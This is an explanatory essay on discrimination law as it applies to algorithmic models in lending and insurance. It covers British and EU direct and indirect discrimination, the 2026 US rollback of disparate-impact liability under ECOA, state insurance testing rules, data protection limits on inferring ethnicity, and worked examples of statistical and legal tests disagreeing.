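Most lawyers treat algorithmic proxies as indirect discrimination, because the model applies one formula to everybody and nobody intends to harm a group. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some amount to direct discrimination.

They rely partly on *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a British case from 1990. The council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so only Mr James had to pay. The council had meant to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because pension age itself depended on sex. It did not matter that the council had a good motive or that its rule did not mention sex.

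On this reasoning, a model could discriminate directly if it learned a criterion that corresponds to a protected group, even if its developers were unaware of it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth also consider a second route to direct discrimination, in which a model learns from people's prejudiced decisions in its training data. They argue that removing the human decision-maker should not turn what would have been direct discrimination into something a company can justify.

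Few proxies match a group as exactly as pension age matched sex at 61, and British courts have generally required an exact match before they treat a criterion as discriminatory in itself. A postcode where three quarters of residents belong to group B plainly falls short. A model that combines 101 weak signals might identify group B correctly 98% of the time, but the law sets no percentage at which a correlation counts as an exact match. *CHEZ* doesn't require an exact match, but its test depends on the reasons for a policy, and a trained model has no reasons in that sense.

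Another objection is that if courts interpreted direct discrimination widely, companies could not defend a useful medical or credit model by showing that it was accurate and that no better alternative existed. Supporters of a wide interpretation can answer that the law already treats doctors and lenders who openly rely on ethnicity this way, except where a specific exemption applies. Their argument is strongest for near-perfect proxies, such as the "husband" category in the census data. Using an ordinary postcode still fits more naturally under indirect discrimination, unless someone chose the postcode because of its residents.

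Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has worked with LinkedIn on the risk of indirect discrimination in job advertising. Employers who advertise on the site can choose an audience by attributes such as current employer, education or group membership. The EHRC's work examined how these attributes can act as proxies, according to *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event notice from the Open Data Institute. An employer might unintentionally steer women towards care or administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The work also covered transparency, ways for users to report problems and fairness testing, and the EHRC made recommendations for advertising platforms. These recommendations are a regulator's advice about a risk and carry much less weight than a court ruling that LinkedIn had broken the law would.

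### Disparate impact in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds including race, national origin, sex and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance. A lender that used a neighbourhood type based partly on benefit claims could therefore be using a proxy for a protected characteristic, even if every resident were white.

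Until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact. A lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, removed this test. Under the rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy in order to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

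The rule defines a proxy narrowly. A bank that picks a postcode to keep out Black applicants breaks the law, but the rule does not prohibit a substitute for race that training produces without anyone at the bank intending it. Nor does the rule address a bank that discovers the substitute in an audit and keeps it because it predicts repayment.

The legal dispute is over whether ECOA's wording covers disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, relying heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the effect of an action. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such phrase and bans only discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. Opponents point out that the Court also held that another section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, even though that section lacks the phrase. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, which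 said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

The Bureau replies that the second housing section is next to an exemption that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that a committee's report cannot replace the words of a statute. Its reading is plausible but doesn't bind the courts, and the housing precedent weighs against it. Two federal appeals courts have also found that ECOA covers disparate impact, although they gave little explanation and the Supreme Court set aside one of the judgments on other grounds.

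The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that four organisations sued in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. The new rule therefore applies in December 2026 while both challenges continue.

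Other federal bodies are also moving away from disparate-impact liability. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that ECOA does not create it. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rules for housing and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026).

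Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims, because a federal department cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. Some state laws also cover disparate impact. A lender that used the same postcode variable in a mortgage model and a car loan model could therefore have to justify its effects only for the mortgages, unless state law also covered the car loans.

The new rule also changes how ECOA treats lenders' choice of neighbourhoods. Regulation B bans statements that would discourage people from applying for credit on prohibited grounds, and regulators had used this ban against lenders that avoided Black neighbourhoods. The CFPB now limits the ban to words and images, so a decision about where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement in itself.

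### Why lenders don't know their applicants' race

American law also explains why so many audits rely on guesses about race and ethnicity. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants for this information. The ban is a form of unawareness, since loan officers cannot act on information they don't have. Mortgages are the main exception, as Xin and colleagues note, because another law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity so that regulators can look for discrimination. Regulation B also lets a lender ask as part of a formal test of its own compliance, but an ordinary car loan application cannot include the question.

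Regulators inferred borrowers' race to make up for the missing data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) relied on such inferences in a case against the car lender Ally Bank in 2013 and in several similar cases up to 2016. Critics questioned whether they were reliable enough to support large penalties. Some commenters on the proposal for the Bureau's 2026 rule asked it to confirm that lenders could still infer race to check their own lending. The Bureau declined to give guidance in the final rule, saying that the necessary detail would not suit a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws under which lenders might need such checks.

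### How firms screen variables

Lenders must decide which inputs to allow without a legal definition of "proxy" that they can calculate. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an American law review article, describes two meanings of the term in the courts. One is a variable equivalent to race in practice, which raises the problem of disparate treatment. The other is a variable that correlates with race closely enough to produce different outcomes. Courts have described location and ancestry as racial proxies, but have declined to apply the label to some hairstyles closely associated with race. The article argues that programmers now make the same kind of judgement, guided only by their own intuitions about race.

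Black and colleagues interviewed people who work on fair lending for a study presented at the FAccT conference in 2026, and Sharma reports several of their findings. Firms combine a reviewer's judgement with improvised statistical checks for variables that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. One interviewee complained that regulators still offered no metrics or concrete guidance.

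Lenders also test the finished model by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If the ratio is low, they may search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap in approval rates. A lender may reject the alternative if it predicts repayment less accurately, so the result depends on how the lender defines its business objective.

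Custom also affects which variables are accepted. Fair-lending staff generally accept credit scores, but they might put an unfamiliar variable with the same statistical relation to race on the red list. The difference can be justified, since a credit score summarises a person's own borrowing, while a postcode describes a neighbourhood. But that justification depends on relevance and fairness, which a correlation doesn't measure. Staff using a traffic-light list also assess variables one at a time, so they can miss complex proxies.

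### Insurance tests in Colorado and New York

Two American states have gone further than the federal government in telling companies how to test for discrimination. A 2021 Colorado law (SB21-169) forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. The state's governance regulation, which requires insurers to document and oversee these models, applied first to life insurance and has covered car and health insurance since October 2025.

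A separate draft regulation from 2023 set out a statistical test for life insurers:

1. Estimate each applicant's race from their name and address using BIFSG.
2. Compare approval rates and premiums between groups, with adjustments for factors such as age and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and reaches five percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums, test the outside data to find which variables contribute to it.

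Xin and colleagues still described this framework as a draft in March 2026. The first step matters because an error in the measured gap like the 29% they found in North Carolina could push an insurer over a 5% threshold or keep it under.

New York's financial regulator explains how it applies existing law to underwriting and pricing in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024). An insurer should first check whether outside data or an AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate and fair explanation for the difference. Even with such an explanation, the insurer should look for a less discriminatory method that meets its needs, and switch if it finds one. The letter suggests several statistical measures but sets no single pass mark.

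New York does not expect insurers to start collecting customers' race. They can use data they already hold or infer group membership by accepted statistical methods. The CFPB has removed the effects test from its lending rule, but an insurer in New York still has to work through much the same questions as that test raised.

### Permission to hold or infer protected data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so an insurer can usually check for sex discrimination with data it already has, but it needs a further legal ground to check for ethnic discrimination.

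These rules also apply when ethnicity is inferred rather than asked for. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish the names of their spouses or partners. The Court held that the names fell within the special categories because they could indirectly reveal an official's sexual orientation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a specific permission. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions were demanding:

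- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
- The provider had to restrict access to the data, protect it and limit its reuse.
- The provider could not pass the data to other parties.
- It had to delete the data once it had corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that came first.

The permission did not cover the insurer in the earlier examples, because the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. It also applied only to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and not to companies that only use one. The ban on passing data to others could make an outside audit harder to arrange.

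The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, addressed the first two problems. It moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them. A company relying on the wider permission should check the adopted wording, particularly how strict the necessity standard is for systems outside the high-risk list. Both versions permit an audit by ethnicity under safeguards, but neither provides the company with data on its customers' ethnicity.

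Britain already has a broader route in the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data to make decisions about individuals, and a person can tell them in writing to stop processing their data. These rules would fit an audit that compares average prices and never uses ethnicity to set anyone's quote.

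Under the ICO's guidance, whether inferred ethnicity counts as special category data depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. An insurer that only stores surnames is not processing data on ethnicity, but an auditor who runs those surnames through a program to estimate ethnicity is deliberately drawing an inference and should assume that the stricter rules for special category data apply.

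Inferred characteristics can be too inaccurate to use even when an organisation has a legal ground for inferring them. When the UK's ICO audited providers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some inferred candidates' ethnicity and gender from their applications, or just from their names. It concluded that this information was not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that providers had often processed it without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. New York accepts inferred race as a practical tool, while the ICO prefers organisations to ask people for this information. Both positions are reasonable given what each jurisdiction lets companies collect.

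### When legal and statistical tests disagree

Two invented lenders show how a company can pass a statistical test and break the law, or the reverse.

Alder has 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B. It approves 70% of each group everywhere except in one small district, where it rejects all 50 applicants, 40 of them from group B. A manager wrote in an email that Alder closed the district because it wanted fewer group B customers. Overall, Alder approves 5,593 applicants from group A (69.9%) and 1,372 from group B (68.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

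Birch uses a model that approves 80% of applicants in areas with few past defaults and 40% in other areas. Nobody at Birch has considered ethnicity. The low-default areas contain 80% of Birch's group A applicants and 40% of its group B applicants, so the model approves 72% of group A and 56% of group B.

| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's approval rate is at least 0.8 of group A's | Passes (0.98) | Fails (0.78) |
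| Gap in approval rates is under five percentage points | Passes (1.3) | Fails (16) |
| ECOA, as the CFPB reads it | Unlawful, because of the intention | Lawful |
| European discrimination law | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination, unless Birch can justify its use of area |

Alder's district would also pass Sharma's proxy test at the strictest setting in the simulations. Group B makes up 20% of applicants, so the threshold is 83%, and Group B's share of the district is below that, at 80%. The decisive evidence is the email, which no analysis of loan data would find. An audit that examines only outcomes cannot rule out intentional discrimination, especially when few people are affected.

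For Birch, the statistics are only the first step in a legal argument. A European court would ask whether area predicts default, and whether Birch could predict it as well with a smaller gap. If the loans were mortgages, an American court could ask similar questions under the Fair Housing Act.

The result of an audit can also depend on which measure of fairness it uses. Banks, Charles and colleagues note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) that common measures conflict when groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers in group A will default, and 500 of 1,000 in group B. A model flags 60% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do default. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 30 of the 800 reliable borrowers in group A (3.8%) and 75 of the 500 in group B (15%), a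 rate four times as high. American disparate-impact law gives little guidance on which of these measures should count.

In the United States, trying to close a racial gap may itself create legal risks. Banks and colleagues distinguish between a model producing a racial disparity, a model doing so through proxies, and a person noticing the disparity and choosing another model to reduce it. A human decision-maker considers race only in the last case. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones. A court could apply similar reasoning to a company that retrains its model to narrow a racial gap, although legal scholars disagree about whether this adjustment amounts to treating individuals differently by race. If Birch audited its model and replaced it with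 one that gave area less weight, it would reduce the disparity but also have a written record that race had influenced its choice.
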